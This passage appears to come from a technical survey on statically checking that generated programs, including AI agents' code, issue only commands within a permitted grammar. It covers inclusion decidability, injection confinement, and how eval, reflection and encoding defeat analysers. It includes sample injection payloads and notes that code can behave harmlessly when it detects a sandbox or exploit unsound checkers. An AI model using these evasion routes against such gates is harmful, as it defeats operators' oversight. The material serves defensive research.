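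The method can, however, start from the target language T. The initial domain has two descriptions, "in T" and top. One description to add is the set of all strings that can be appended to any command in T and leave it in T. For T = `ls( [a-z0-9]+)*`, this set is `( [a-z0-9]+)*`. With it, Program A's loop needs no widening, because `ls` is in T and, as long as `i` prints as digits, each new entry is in the added set, so the longer command is also in T. If T is regular, completing the domain for concatenation adds only finitely many descriptions. The analysis only needs to know which state of T's automaton a string leads to from each starting state, and a finite automaton has finitely many such combinations.

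## Deciding whether every possible string fits the grammar

Whichever domain an analysis uses, it ends with a description of a set S of strings at the sink, and the checker has to decide whether S lies inside the target language T. The strings outside T form its complement, T̄, and

S ⊆ T exactly when S ∩ T̄ = ∅.

The checker therefore builds a description of S ∩ T̄ and searches it for a string. If it finds none, the program passes. Any string it finds is a counterexample, which S contains and the target grammar forbids.

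### The check on Programs A and B

The target language `ls( [a-z0-9]+)*` has an automaton with five states. To build the complement, the checker adds a sixth state, "rejected", which the automaton enters on any character it has no rule for and never leaves. The checker then swaps accepting and non-accepting states. This swap is correct only for a deterministic automaton. A nondeterministic one can have two paths for the same string, one ending in an accepting state and one not, so it may accept that string both before and after the swap.

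For Program A, the analysis supplies an eight-state automaton for `ls( dir[0-9]+)*`. The checker runs it alongside the target's automaton on the same text and records which pairs of states they can reach together:

| Text so far | Can the program stop here? | State of the target's automaton | Does the target permit this text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | no | start | no |
| `l` | no | after `l` | no |
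| `ls` | yes | after `ls` | yes |
| `ls` and a space | no | after a space | no |
| `ls d` | no | inside a word | yes |
| `ls di` | no | inside a word | yes |
| `ls dir` | no | inside a word | yes |
| `ls dir0` | yes | inside a word | yes |

Another digit after `ls dir0` leads to the same pair, and a space leads back to the pair in the fourth row. These eight pairs therefore cover every command the description allows. A counterexample would need a row with "yes" in the second column and "no" in the last. No row has both, so the intersection is empty and Program A passes.

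Program B's description is `ls( dir[0-9]+)* Σ*`. If the checker explores the pairs in order of text length, the first counterexample it finds is a shortest one. In this case, that is `ls` followed by a single space, which the program sends if `n` is 0 and the file is empty. The target doesn't allow a trailing space, so the checker is right to reject the program, but this command is harmless. To find out whether the program could do damage, the operator can limit the search to strings in which a letter follows a semicolon. The shortest counterexample is then `ls ;a`, which runs a second command called `a`.

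A counterexample may also be a string that the program can never send, because S is an over-approximation. In one of Minamide's examples, a PHP program uses a loop to print the same form field twice without cleaning it. His analyser found a real flaw, but the page it reported had a single `<script>` tag, which is impossible because the loop always runs twice.

### What an algorithm can decide, and at what cost

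Whether an algorithm can decide inclusion depends on the types of the two languages:

| Program's strings | Target | Decidable? | Reason | Worst-case cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| regular | regular | yes | the complement and the intersection are regular | polynomial if the target's automaton is deterministic, otherwise PSPACE-complete |
| context-free | regular | yes | the intersection is context-free, and an algorithm can test whether it is empty | polynomial if the target's automaton is deterministic, otherwise EXPTIME-complete |
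| regular | deterministic context-free | yes | the complement is also deterministic context-free | polynomial |
| context-free | context-free | no | an algorithm would solve the halting problem | none exists |

A deterministic context-free language is one that a parser with a stack can recognise without having to choose between moves. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. They have no known polynomial-time algorithm, and EXPTIME-complete problems provably have none.

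Both computationally demanding cases come from making the target's automaton deterministic, which can make it exponentially larger. An operator can do this once, when writing the policy, and reuse the result for every program. The program's automaton can stay nondeterministic because the checker only intersects it.

When the program's description is a grammar, the checker combines it with the automaton for T̄. For each nonterminal X and each pair of states i and j, it creates a nonterminal X_ij, which generates the strings of X that take the automaton from i to j. A production X → Y Z then becomes

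X_ik → Y_ij Z_jk, for all states i, j and k.

The intersection is empty if the start symbol generates no string that leads from the automaton's start state to an accepting state. Minamide gives the complexity of this test as O(m³n³), where m is the number of symbols in the grammar and n the number of states.

A checker can also test inclusion without building the target's complement. *A Uniform Framework for Language Inclusion Problems* (Doveri, Ganty and Weil-Kennedy, 2024) describes a method that generates strings from the program's grammar in rounds. For each string, it records every pair of states (p, q) where the string takes the target's automaton from p to q. If a string v has every pair that u has, then v belongs to the target whenever u does. This is still true when the grammar puts the same text around both strings, so the method only needs to test u. An automaton has finitely many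 sets of pairs, so new rounds eventually add nothing and the method can stop.

For Program A, `ls` and `ls dir0` have different sets of pairs, but `ls dir0 dir0` has the same set as `ls dir0`. Testing only `ls` and `ls dir0` therefore shows whether the command fits the grammar for every value of `n`. *Complete Abstractions for Checking Language Inclusion* (2019) derives algorithms of this kind by treating the inclusion check as an abstract interpretation. The abstract domain has to be complete for adding a character at either end of a string.

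Grammars also help with very long strings. Suppose a program starts with `a` and then doubles the string in each of 40 statements. It sends more than a trillion characters, but its grammar has only about 40 productions. For grammars like this one, in which each nonterminal generates at most one string, Doveri and colleagues give a polynomial-time check that doesn't write the string out.

### Why context-free inclusion is undecidable

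The complement of a context-free language may not be context-free, so the standard method fails when the target is an arbitrary context-free language. The complement of a deterministic context-free language is also deterministic context-free, but *On the complexity of the universality and inclusion problems* (2020) notes that inclusion between two such languages is also undecidable.

The proof writes the run of a machine M as a log that lists the machine's successive configurations, c₀, c₁, c₂ and so on, with every second one written backwards. A parser can check the step from c₀ to c₁ by putting c₀ on its stack and taking it off while reading the reversed c₁. It can then use the empty stack to check the step from c₂ to c₃. It cannot check the step from c₁ to c₂ as well, because it has no copy of c₁ left.

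Let L₁ be the set of logs in which the steps from c₀ to c₁, from c₂ to c₃ and so on are correct, and L₂ the set in which the steps from c₁ to c₂, from c₃ to c₄ and so on are correct. Every log in either set also begins with M's starting configuration and ends with a halting one. Both sets are deterministic context-free languages. A log in both sets records a complete halting run of M, so M runs forever exactly when L₁ is contained in the complement of L₂. An algorithm for deciding inclusion would therefore solve the halting problem.

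The same construction shows that the problem remains undecidable even when the program's strings have a simple description, if the target can be any context-free language. The strings that are not complete, correct logs also form a context-free language, which contains every string exactly when M runs forever. So no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary context-free language contains all of Σ*.

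### Shrinking the target

An operator who wants to permit nested commands such as `$( )` to unlimited depth needs a context-free target T. Replacing T with a smaller regular language T′ can make the check decidable. If S ⊆ T′ and T′ ⊆ T, then S ⊆ T, so accepting a program remains safe. However, the checker also rejects programs whose strings are all in T but not all in T′.

Christensen and colleagues checked SQL queries in Java programs against a regular language of common queries, whose deterministic automaton has 631 states. This language caused no false alarms in their experiments, but a generated program could easily use a less common kind of query.

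Any approximation of the target grammar must only remove strings, whereas an approximation of the program's possible output must only add them. The Mohri–Nederhof transformation can add strings, so it is unsafe for a target grammar. For example, if the target required equal numbers of `0`s and `1`s around `abc`, the transformed version would also permit `0abc`.

Minamide obtains smaller targets by limiting how deeply a string may nest. For round brackets, let D₀ contain only the empty string, and let Dᵢ₊₁ contain every sequence of bracket pairs, each with a string from Dᵢ inside. D₁ contains `()()`, and D₂ also contains `(()())`. Every Dᵢ is regular because an automaton can track a limited depth with a limited number of states. The checker tries i = 1, 2, 3 and so on until the program's strings fit.

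Minamide used this method to check whether opening and closing HTML tags match, correcting mistakes in the programs until they passed:

| Program | Maximum depth | Mistakes found | Seconds for the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| webchess | 9 | 1 | 123 |
| faqforge | 10 | 30 | 46 |
| phpwims | 9 | 7 | 64 |
| timeclock | 14 | 11 | 146 |
| schoolmate | 17 | 14 | 7,581 |

The check took far longer than extracting the grammar. Minamide attributes this to the large automaton required for each depth. Such automata grow quickly. In *Seventy Years of Parsing*, Lucas, Anantharaman and Smith use a construction with a separate state for every possible sequence of open brackets. With three kinds of tag and a maximum depth of nine, it needs 29,524 states, plus one for rejection, even if each tag counts as a single symbol.

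No depth limit is high enough for a program whose output can nest without end, even if its brackets always match. Minamide left out the bulletin board tagit because its users can nest tags to any depth.

Some languages with unlimited nesting still allow an exact check. In a visibly pushdown language, each symbol always opens a level, always closes one or always does neither. Lucas and colleagues list these languages as closed under complement, and under intersection if both languages assign symbols the same roles. The standard method therefore works when both the program's strings and the target have this form. HTML suits this approach if each tag is treated as one symbol. Shell text fits less well, because a bracket inside quotation marks doesn't open a level.

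### Parsing strings before they exist

*Abstract Parsing* (Doh, Kim and Schmidt, 2009) still checks strings against a context-free grammar, and runs the grammar's parser during the analysis. It combines data-flow analysis, which follows values through a program, with LR parsing, a standard compiler technique. An LR parser reads text from left to right and keeps the unfinished parts on a stack. When the top of the stack matches the right-hand side of a production, and the parser's rules call for it, the parser replaces those symbols with the nonterminal on the left.

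Suppose that the target grammar is S → x | ( S ), and that a program builds its string like this:

```
let s = "x";
for (let i = 0; i < n; i++) s = "(" + s + ")";
run(s);
```

When the parser reads the initial `x`, it puts S on the stack. The string after one round is `(x)`, which the parser handles in three steps:

| Character | Stack afterwards |
|---|---|
| `(` | ( |
| `x` | ( S |
| `)` | S |

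Both strings add one S to the stack. Abstract parsing describes a string by its effect on the parser, so the description of `s` stops changing after one round. The analysis can therefore accept the program for every `n`, although the nesting has no limit.

Because the general problem is undecidable, a sound version of this method must also reject some correct programs. For example, a program might write `n` opening brackets in one loop, then an `x`, then `n` closing brackets in a second loop. After the first loop, the stack can hold any number of brackets. To finish, the analysis has to merge these possible stacks into one description. This loses the exact number of brackets, so the analysis cannot show that the second loop closes them all.

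Doh and colleagues tested the 2009 method on PHP programs. Their later report, *Static command-injection-attack detection based on abstract parsing* (Doh, Kim and Schmidt, 2012), adds transducers for string operations and attributes that carry information beyond syntax. With these, the analysis checks that a script's documents are both well formed and protected from command injection. These are separate requirements because a well-formed string can still contain an attack.

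### Conforming strings that are still attacks

Suppose that the target is `rm( [a-z0-9]+)+`, which permits the deletion of any number of files with simple names, and that a program reads one file name and deletes that file:

```
if (/^[a-z0-9]+( [a-z0-9]+)*$/.test(name)) run("rm " + name);
```

Every string this program can send is in the target language, so the program passes the inclusion check. But whoever chooses `name` can still add an argument to the command. If `name` is `draft notes`, the shell splits it at the space and deletes two files, `draft` and `notes`.

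Buro and Mastroeni, in *Abstract Code Injection*, observe that many papers try to prevent code injection but few define it. The definition that Wassermann and Su use is based on the structure of the finished string. Take a grammar with start symbol Q, and write α ⇒* β if its productions can turn α into β. Divide the finished string into σ₁σ₂σ₃, where σ₂ is the inserted data. Then σ₂ is syntactically confined if there is a nonterminal X such that

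Q ⇒* σ₁Xσ₃ and X ⇒* σ₂.

The inserted text must fill exactly the place of one grammatical unit. An injection attack is a string in which the inserted text isn't confined to a single unit.

The result depends on how the grammar divides a command into units. Let W stand for a single word, and compare two grammars for the same target:

- C → `rm ` W | C ` ` W
- C → `rm ` L, with L → W | L ` ` W

`draft notes` is not confined under the first grammar, because no nonterminal can generate two words in that position, but it is confined under the second, where L can. Wassermann and Su let inserted data take the place of any nonterminal, but they note that a policy could restrict which ones are allowed. An operator who wants each insertion to be a single file name would permit only W.

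### Checking confinement in a PHP program

Wassermann and Su built a static check for confinement in SQL queries. Their main example is the application that tests a user ID against `[0-9]+` without anchors. An attacker can enter `1'; DROP TABLE unp_user; --`, which passes the test because it contains a digit. The application then sends

```
SELECT * FROM unp_user WHERE userid='1'; DROP TABLE unp_user; --'
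```

The attacker's quotation mark ends the user ID, a second statement deletes the table of users, and the two hyphens turn the leftover quotation mark into a comment. The inserted text begins inside a quoted value and ends inside a comment, so it isn't a unit of the SQL grammar.

The analysis first extracts a grammar of the program's queries and labels the nonterminals whose text comes from outside. The label "direct" marks data that a user supplies immediately, such as a field in a web address. "Indirect" marks data from a source that users may have influenced earlier, such as the result of a database query. With some productions merged, the grammar for the example is:

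```
Q → "SELECT * FROM unp_user WHERE userid='" U "'"
U → Σ* [0-9] Σ*        (direct)
```

The production for U reflects the unanchored test. When the analysis intersects a grammar with an automaton or applies a transducer, it copies the label of each nonterminal X to every new nonterminal X_ij. The labels therefore still show which parts of a query came from outside, even after the program has filtered them.

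The checker then examines each labelled nonterminal. It first looks for strings with an odd number of unescaped quotation marks, since these can't be confined in any query. (An escaped quotation mark has a backslash before it and counts as ordinary text.) U generates `1'`, so the checker reports a flaw.

This count isn't enough, because `1' OR 'a'='a` has four quotation marks and makes the query return every user. The checker therefore also tests whether each labelled nonterminal always stands inside a quoted value. It replaces U with a new symbol t and uses an intersection with a regular language to test whether an odd number of unescaped quotation marks always comes before t. Here there is always exactly one, so U is always inside a quoted value. An unescaped quotation mark in U would end that value early, so the checker uses another intersection to find strings that contain one. If the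 programmer had written `^[0-9]+$`, U would generate only digits, and the checker would classify it as safe.

The context also matters for data outside quotation marks. If a query ends in `WHERE userid=` followed by the input, the input `1 OR 1=1` makes it return every user without using any quotation marks. An analysis that treated text as safe once the program had escaped its quotation marks would miss this attack. Wassermann and Su's checker accepts unquoted data if it can only be a number. Otherwise, it checks whether the nonterminal can produce a string that could never be confined, such as `DROP WHERE`, and reports the nonterminal if so.

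For the remaining cases, the checker would need to know whether the strings of a labelled nonterminal all belong to the same unit of SQL, which is a question of inclusion between context-free languages. It instead uses a stricter test called derivability, which tries to match each nonterminal of the program's grammar with a symbol of the SQL grammar so that, for every production X → γ, the symbol matched with X can derive the translated version of γ. If such a matching exists, inclusion holds.

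The test can fail even when two grammars generate the same language. For example, A → aA | a and B → Ba | a both generate one or more `a`s. If A is matched with B, the production A → aA requires B to derive `aB`, but any nonterminal in a string derived from B comes first. The checker then reports a possible flaw. The method is sound because the checker reports every nonterminal that it can't prove safe.

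### Results on five applications

Wassermann and Su tested the tool on five PHP applications. They sorted the reports about direct data into real flaws and false alarms. They did not sort the reports about indirect data, because that would require assumptions about what the database may contain.

| Application | Lines | Time for the confinement check | Real flaws (direct) | False alarms (direct) | Indirect reports |
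|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e107 | 132,850 | 35 min 36 s | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| EVE Activity Tracker | 905 | 0.06 s | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Tiger PHP News System | 7,961 | 5.4 s | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Utopia News Pro | 5,611 | 2 min 9 s | 14 | 2 | 12 |
| Warp Content MS | 23,003 | 0.08 s | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Three of the flaws in Utopia News Pro came from unanchored patterns. The flaw in e107 was that the program read a value from a cookie, which a user can edit, and put it into a query in a different file. One of the indirect reports also looks like a real flaw. The program checked a user's ID from the database before inserting it into a query, but not the user's name, which came from the same place.

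The two false alarms in Utopia News Pro came from PHP's type conversions, which treat the empty string and `0` as false. The program skipped its digit test when an input counted as false, but it also skipped the later query in that case, so no untested input reached the query. The analyser didn't connect the two conditions. In Tiger, the false alarms came from a cleaning routine that handled each character according to its numeric code, which the analyser didn't model.

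The share of false alarms among the direct reports doesn't measure the proportion of safe programs that the tool would reject. If the tool had blocked every program with a report, it would have let through only Warp. Three of the other four applications had confirmed flaws, and the fourth, Tiger, had three false alarms and two unclassified reports. Five applications are too few to estimate a rejection rate, and Wassermann and Su had to edit two of them by hand because the analyser didn't support some of the PHP features in the code.

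Confinement has a more basic limitation for generated programs, because it treats the program's own constants as trustworthy. A program that contains only `run("rm -r *")` inserts no outside data, so it can't violate confinement. A web developer may reasonably trust the constants in their own code, but an operator who distrusts the agent can't trust the constants in the code it writes. Generated code needs both the inclusion check, to restrict what the program itself may send, and confinement, to restrict what its data can change.

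One inclusion check can enforce both if the analysis puts markers around outside data. Wassermann and Su describe an earlier tool of theirs that did this at run time, with delimiters around user input and a modified grammar for parsing the query. In a static version, the markers ⟨ and ⟩ would exist only in the analysis and would be characters that no real string contains. The target for the file-deleting program could then be

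`rm( [a-z0-9]+| ⟨[a-z0-9]+⟩)+`

which allows only one word between a pair of markers. The program's description becomes `rm ⟨[a-z0-9]+( [a-z0-9]+)*⟩`, and the checker rejects it with a counterexample such as `rm ⟨a a⟩`.

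## Code built at run time and other dynamic features

An inclusion check compares the strings at a sink with the target grammar, so the analyser must first find the sinks. In Programs A, B and C, it can do this by reading the program text, which contains a single call to `run`. Other programs create new code at run time, or call a function whose name they compute, so their text doesn't show every call to `run`.

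Missing a call is worse than losing track of a string. If the analyser finds the call to `run` but can't determine its string, it describes the string as top (any string), and the checker rejects the program. If the analyser misses the call too, the checker has nothing to compare with the grammar, so it can't flag the call.

### Text that becomes code

JavaScript's `eval` function takes a string and runs it as code. In the following program, `readFile` returns the text of a file:

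```
let cmd = "ls";
eval(readFile("step.txt"));
run(cmd);
```

The program would send `ls` if the second line were removed, but with that line, which commands it sends depends on what the file contains. If the file contains `cmd = "rm notes"`, the last line sends a different command. If it contains `run("rm notes")`, the second line itself sends a command.

Code run by a direct call to `eval` can use every variable visible at that point. *The Eval that Men Do* (Richards, Hammer and colleagues, 2011) points out that it can even redefine built-in objects such as `Array`. *Analyzing Dynamic Code* (Arceri and Mastroeni, 2020) concludes that the only sound way to treat unseen code is to assume it can leave the program's memory in any state. The analyser then loses everything it had established about `cmd`. A command checker must also assume that the second line may send any string to any sink.

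Searching a program's text for `eval(` does not find every call to `eval`, because the program can give the function another name with `let f = eval`. Richards and colleagues list eight ways to turn text into code in a browser. `Function` builds a function from strings, `setTimeout` can run a string after a delay, and a page can write a new script tag into itself.

### Properties with computed names

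A JavaScript program can compute the name of the property that it reads or writes:

```
let job = { text: "ls", note: "" };
job[key] = value;
run(job.text);
```

If `key` can only be `note`, the command is still `ls`. If the analyser has no information about `key`, the second line may have replaced `text`, so the analyser has to join the old value with the new one. If `value` came from a file, the join is top and the checker rejects the program.

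Array elements are properties too. Suppose `parts` is the array `["ls", "dir0"]`, and a program sets `parts[key] = 0` before joining the elements with spaces into a command. The command is `0 dir0` if `key` is `0`, and `ls 0` if `key` is `1`. If `key` is `length`, the assignment empties the array and the command is the empty string. Such special cases are part of the reason Kashyap and colleagues track what kind of object each value is.

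Properties can also hold functions:

```
let tools = { clean: s => s.trim() };
tools[key] = run;
tools.clean(name);
```

If `key` is `clean`, the last line sends `name` to the shell, even though it looks like a call to a harmless cleaning function. An analyser that cannot rule out that value of `key` has to treat the line as a sink.

One write with unknown names can affect objects that the line doesn't mention:

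```
let box = {}, job = {};
box[k1][k2] = value;
run(job.text || "ls");
```

The last line sends `ls` if `job` has no text. But a JavaScript object inherits any property it lacks from another object, its prototype, and objects written with braces normally share the same prototype. If `k1` is `__proto__`, `box[k1]` is this shared prototype. If `k2` is `text` and `value` is `rm notes`, every such object without its own `text` now inherits `rm notes`, and the last line sends it.

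An analyser that has no information about `k1` and `k2` must therefore add `value` to the possible results of every property that an object might inherit. If `value` may be a function, calls to inherited methods may run it. Its body may contain more writes with unknown names, which add more possible values and calls, so a single assignment can make the analysis less precise across the whole program.

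Reading a property with an unknown name can be as dangerous as calling `eval`:

```
let f = () => {};
let make = f[key];
make(text)();
```

Every ordinary function inherits a property called `constructor`, which holds `Function`. If `key` is `constructor`, the last line turns `text` into a new function and runs it, even though the words `eval` and `Function` don't appear in the program.

A precise description of the property name narrows down which properties a write could change. If a program writes to `job["opt" + i]` and `i` prints as digits, the name matches `opt[0-9]+`, so the write cannot change `text` or reach the prototype. Arceri, Pasqua and Mastroeni (2019) use automata to describe property names in *An abstract domain for objects in dynamic programming languages*. They define their analysis for a toy language modelled on real dynamic languages.

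### Modules and methods chosen by name

A program can load another file of code under a computed name:

```
let part = readFile("plugin.txt");
let tool = await import("./" + part + ".js");
tool.start(run);
```

The analysis can determine that the path starts with `./` and ends with `.js`. If it could also show that `part` is either `csv` or `json`, it could read both files and analyse the program with each. If `part` is unknown, the module could be almost any JavaScript file on the machine, because `part` may begin with `../` and lead out of the directory. The module could even be a file that the program has just written, in which case `import`, like `eval`, runs code from a string that the program built.

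Java separates code from strings more strictly, but its reflection library lets a program look up classes and methods by name while it runs. *SEA* gives an example based on ransomware for Android phones, here slightly shortened:

```
String m = coded.replaceAll("[RhwmXlASvutjWHJQxa]", "").substring(10, 14);
Method method = klass.getMethod(m, Integer.class);
method.invoke(cameraId);
```

The variable `coded` holds a constant string of 42 letters, and `klass` is the phone's camera class. The first line deletes the listed letters and takes four of those that remain, which spell `open`. The program then calls the camera's `open` method, although that name never appears in the source code. Because the string and the operations are fixed, an analyser can evaluate the first line and find the name. If one of the four letters came from outside the program, the analyser would have to consider every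 method whose name fits the other three.

### Outside data and encoded text

Data from a network has the same effect as the file in Program B:

```
let reply = await fetch(url);
let name = await reply.text();
run("ls " + name);
```

The checker rejects this program too, unless the code first tests `name` as Program C does. The call to `fetch` is also a sink, so `url` must match a grammar of permitted requests.

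The analyser could read a file on the operator's own machine in advance. This is safe only if nothing can change the file before the program reads it, and the program's own earlier commands may change it.

The consequences are more serious when a program runs the data as code. *Practical Blended Taint Analysis for JavaScript* (Wei and Ryder, 2013) describes pages that pass a server's reply straight to `eval`, which lets whoever controls the reply run code in the page. Wei and Ryder saw this pattern on bing.com.

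Programs can also store text in an encoded form:

```
let hidden = "cm0gbm90ZXM=";
let cmd = atob(hidden);
run(cmd);
```

The function `atob` decodes base64, which represents arbitrary data with 64 ordinary characters and `=` for padding. Here the decoded command is `rm notes`. An analyser with a rule for `atob` can decode the constant and reject the program because of that command. Without such a rule, it must use top, meaning any string, and reject the program because the command could be anything. Decoding turns each group of four characters into up to three, independently of the other groups, so a transducer can decode a whole regular language exactly.

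Static analysis cannot decrypt a command if the key arrives only at run time. With a cipher that combines each character with one character of an unknown key, the same encrypted text can decode to any string of the same length, so the analysis can determine at most the command's length.

### How often programs use eval

Richards and colleagues measured the use of `eval` on popular websites in March 2011. They modified a browser engine to record what each page's JavaScript did, including every string that it passed to `eval`, and visited the sites in three ways:

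| Sites | Kind of visit | Sites using `eval` | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| top 100 | a person used each site for 1 to 5 minutes | 82% | 7,078 |
| top 10,000 | the browser loaded the page and waited 30 seconds | 50% | 158,994 |
| top 10,000 | the same, with up to 30 random clicks | 52% | 384,286 |

The 550,358 calls received 337 MB of text. In a separate count by mechanism, `eval` itself appeared on only 23% of the sites in the second row, so the 50% probably includes related functions. `eval` accounted for clearly less than half of the uses of code-creating mechanisms, so an analyser that handles only `eval` would miss most of the code these pages created.

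Much of this use was unnecessary. Programmers often wrote `eval("foo." + x)` where `foo[x]` would do, or used `eval` to read data that JavaScript can now read with `JSON.parse`. In the recordings of people using sites by hand, 76% of the strings belonged to categories in which ordinary features could replace most calls. The share must be lower in the other two sets of recordings, because 29% and 33% of their strings fitted none of the categories.

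Replacing `eval("foo." + x)` with `foo[x]` can change a program's behaviour. If `x` is `a; run("rm notes")`, the `eval` version sends a command, while `foo[x]` only looks up a property with that whole string as its name. An operator would prefer the second result, but a tool that is meant to preserve behaviour must first show that `x` is a plain name. The new version also still contains a computed property name.

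Jensen, Jonsson and Møller (2012), in *Remedying the Eval that Men Do*, automated such replacements inside a static analyser. Their transformation is sound and removed many nontrivial calls from a small collection of patterns taken from popular sites, but it sometimes has to give up. Wei and Ryder found a case on xing.com that it cannot transform. In simplified form:

```
for (n = 1; n < 20; n++) {
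  eval("s.prop" + n + "=myUe(s.prop" + n + ")");
}
```

A programmer could write the body as `s["prop" + n] = myUe(s["prop" + n])`. In *Eval begone!* (2012), Meawad, Richards and colleagues present Evalorizer, a semi-automatic tool that helps programmers remove unneeded `eval` calls, and use it to remove `eval` from a real website.

Malware writers have a reason to make such replacement difficult. Arceri and Mastroeni ran 192 samples of JavaScript malware from 2017 and found that at least 53% called `eval`. At least 23% of those hid the call, for instance by assembling the function's name from pieces. The samples made 121 calls to `eval` in total, and the program had built the argument to every one with loops or string operations.

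These figures are weak evidence of how often AI agents use `eval`, since neither collection contains their code. Banning `eval` is also more practical for generated programs than it was for the web. A browser that refused to run it in 2011 would have broken a large share of the web, whereas an operator who rejects a generated program can ask the agent for a version without it, which is often easy to write.

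### Analysing the code that eval may run

A string analysis can describe the argument of `eval` in the same way as the argument of `run`. The question is then what the program does after running one of the described strings. *SEA* answers it by turning the description into a program and analysing that program too. Arceri and Mastroeni refined the method and proved that the constructed program covers every valid piece of code in the description. They use this example, in which `a++` adds 1 to `a`:

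```
x = 1; a = 1; y = "a++;";
while (x < 10) {
  y = y + y;
  eval(y);
  x++;
}
```

If the analyser treats `eval(y)` as unknown code, `x` could have any value after the call. In fact the code only changes `a`, and the analyser can establish this in four steps:

1. Widening gives a description of `y` as any number of copies of `a++;`.
2. The analyser groups the characters on the automaton's transitions into pieces that end with a semicolon or a brace. The automaton now reads a whole statement, `a++;`, in one transition.
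3. It translates the automaton into a program. A loop in the automaton becomes a `while` loop with an unknown condition, and a choice between paths becomes an `if` with an unknown condition. Here the result is `while (*) { a++; }`.
4. It analyses this small program, starting from what it knows about the variables at the call.

The small program never assigns to `x`, so the analysis can still show that `x` lies between 1 and 9 at the start of each round.

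In step 3, the analyser replaces fragments that are not valid code with a statement that does nothing. In full JavaScript, however, `eval` throws an error if its argument is invalid. An enclosing `catch` block may then run and may contain a sink, so the analysis has to follow that path as well.

*SEA* compares its results with those of TAJS, which at the time could analyse a call to `eval` only if its argument was a single known string. In one test, the text was `a:=a+1;` if `x` was positive and `b:=b+1;` if it was negative. TAJS could determine only that the text was a string, and stopped with an error. SEA built a program with both assignments under an unknown condition and continued. Across 70 test programs, SEA spent most of the additional time analysing the programs it had constructed, which it did not simplify first.

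Both analysers work on small languages without functions or objects. Arceri and Mastroeni tested theirs on 20 patterns of `eval` use extracted from real malware, after removing everything their language lacked and translating the rest. The tests therefore show which kinds of string manipulation the method can handle, but not whether it could analyse a complete JavaScript program, or even one that calls `run` inside `eval`.

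Code inside `eval` may call `eval` again. If `x` holds the string `eval(x)`, then `eval(x)` never finishes, and an analyser that follows every call never finishes either. *SEA* sets a maximum depth and proposes a rule for anything deeper: assume that the code may give any value to each variable whose name occurs in the string. This rule can miss a change. The string

```
eval('c' + 'md = "rm notes"')
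```

changes `cmd`, but the name `cmd` does not occur in it. A sound rule has to give up on every variable that the code can reach.

### When the set of programs is infinite

The translation in step 3 works when each loop in the automaton reads whole statements. Mastroeni and Arceri (2021), in *Improving Dynamic Code Analysis by Code Abstraction*, show what happens otherwise:

```
str = "x=5";
while (i < 3) { str = str + "5"; i = i + 1; }
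eval(str + ";");
```

If `i` is unknown at the start, the text may be `x=5;`, `x=55;`, `x=555;` and so on. The loop in the automaton reads a single digit in the middle of a statement. A `while` loop cannot repeat part of a number, and no finite program in the ordinary syntax can list all these assignments separately. The earlier analyser returns the set of all strings here, losing all precision.

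Mastroeni and Arceri let one step of the constructed program stand for a set of statements. The step `x=5⁺`, where the raised plus means "one or more fives", covers all the assignments in the example. The analyser must then make this step less precise until its own domains can represent the effect. If it records only the signs of numbers, the step becomes "assign some positive number to `x`". This loses the digits, but the analysis still shows that no other variable has changed.

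This depends on the completeness property described earlier for string operations, applied here to code. For example, a set of statements that assign a number from 1 to 5 is too fine for an analysis of signs, which would treat the result as any positive number. Enlarging the set to include assignments of any positive number makes it match what the analysis can describe.

For commands, the same idea could turn a set of statements into the single step `cmd = "ls dir[0-9]+"`, where the quoted text is a pattern. A domain of automata can describe this set of values exactly, so the command could still pass the inclusion check.

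The published implementation constructs these abstract programs, but the analyser could not yet interpret them. The paper gives no soundness proof for the construction algorithm and assumes that every string in the automaton is valid code. Unknown text also remains a problem. Suppose that a program runs

```
eval('cmd = "ls ' + name + '"');
```

and `name` comes from a file. If the file contains `"; run("rm notes"); "`, its first quotation mark ends the value of `cmd`, and the rest runs as code. With no restriction on `name`, the set of possible programs includes ones with any effect at all, and every sound analysis has to return top. If the program first tests `name` against `^[a-z]+$`, the name cannot contain a quotation mark and always stays inside the value.

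### Recording the code that runs

Another approach is to run the program, record the code it creates, and analyse that code afterwards. Wei and Ryder call this blended analysis. Their tool records the functions that a web page calls, the number of arguments in each call and any code the page generates. It then removes branches that did not run and searches the remaining code for places where untrusted data reaches a sensitive operation.

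The blended method was clearly better than two purely static analyses at finding faults in existing software. On pages from 12 of the 25 most popular websites, it found 13 distinct violations across six of the sites and raised one false alarm. The static analyses each found fewer than half of the 13, and one of them failed to finish within ten minutes on 41% of the pages.

Wei and Ryder describe the method as "practical but unsafe", because it covers only the runs that it observed. This limitation is decisive for an untrusted program:

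```
if (Date.now() > start) {
  eval(readFile("step.txt"));
}
```

If `start` is tomorrow's date, every recording made today misses the code in the file. Recording the program also means running it, so the operator needs an isolated environment where its commands can do no harm. Someone who controls the program can make it issue only harmless commands whenever it detects that environment.

*SEA* describes a Java tool, TamiFlex, that uses recorded runs in a similar way. It replaces each reflective call with the code observed during earlier runs. The result is sound for those runs, and the tool produces a warning if the program behaves differently. An operator could turn the warning into a run-time check that stops the program.

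### Rejecting whatever the analyser cannot follow

These features may seem irrelevant to safety, since an operator can reject any program that the analyser fails to understand. The operator would reject some harmless programs but never let a harmful one through.

This argument depends on the analyser reporting top, meaning any string is possible, when it can't determine a value. The earlier program sets `cmd` to `ls`, runs the contents of a file with `eval`, and then calls `run(cmd)`. An analyser that skips over `eval` never reports top. It finds `ls` at the only visible sink, and because `ls` is in the target language, the checker accepts the program whatever the file contains.

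Richards and colleagues noted in 2011 that research on JavaScript commonly ignored `eval`, assumed that programs used it only in harmless ways, or produced a warning and then ignored its effects. In 2014, Kashyap and colleagues described most existing analyses of the full language as intentionally unsound. Ignoring some effects can be sensible when people are looking for mistakes in their own code, since an analyser that reports every possible effect of `eval` may produce too many alarms to be useful. But if a gate for untrusted code ignores those effects, an attacker can use them to get harmful code past it.

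JSAI, the analyser that Kashyap and colleagues built, aims for soundness and doesn't try to model `eval`. It warns if a program might call `eval`, and a gate would have to treat that warning as a rejection. None of the 28 programs in their benchmark suite used `eval`, so the restriction had no effect there. JSAI covers the third edition of the JavaScript standard, from 1999, which has no `let`, arrow functions or `import`, so even Program A would need rewriting before JSAI could analyse it.

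An analyser intended to be sound may still contain mistakes. While formalising their own work, Kashyap and colleagues found previously unknown soundness errors in TAJS, including a group related to how JavaScript handles exceptions. They tested their own account of the language on more than a million programs, most of them randomly generated, and the output matched that of SpiderMonkey, the JavaScript engine in Firefox. This is good evidence that they understood how JavaScript behaves, but they tested only the interpreter that runs programs on real values, not the analyser that runs them on descriptions of values.

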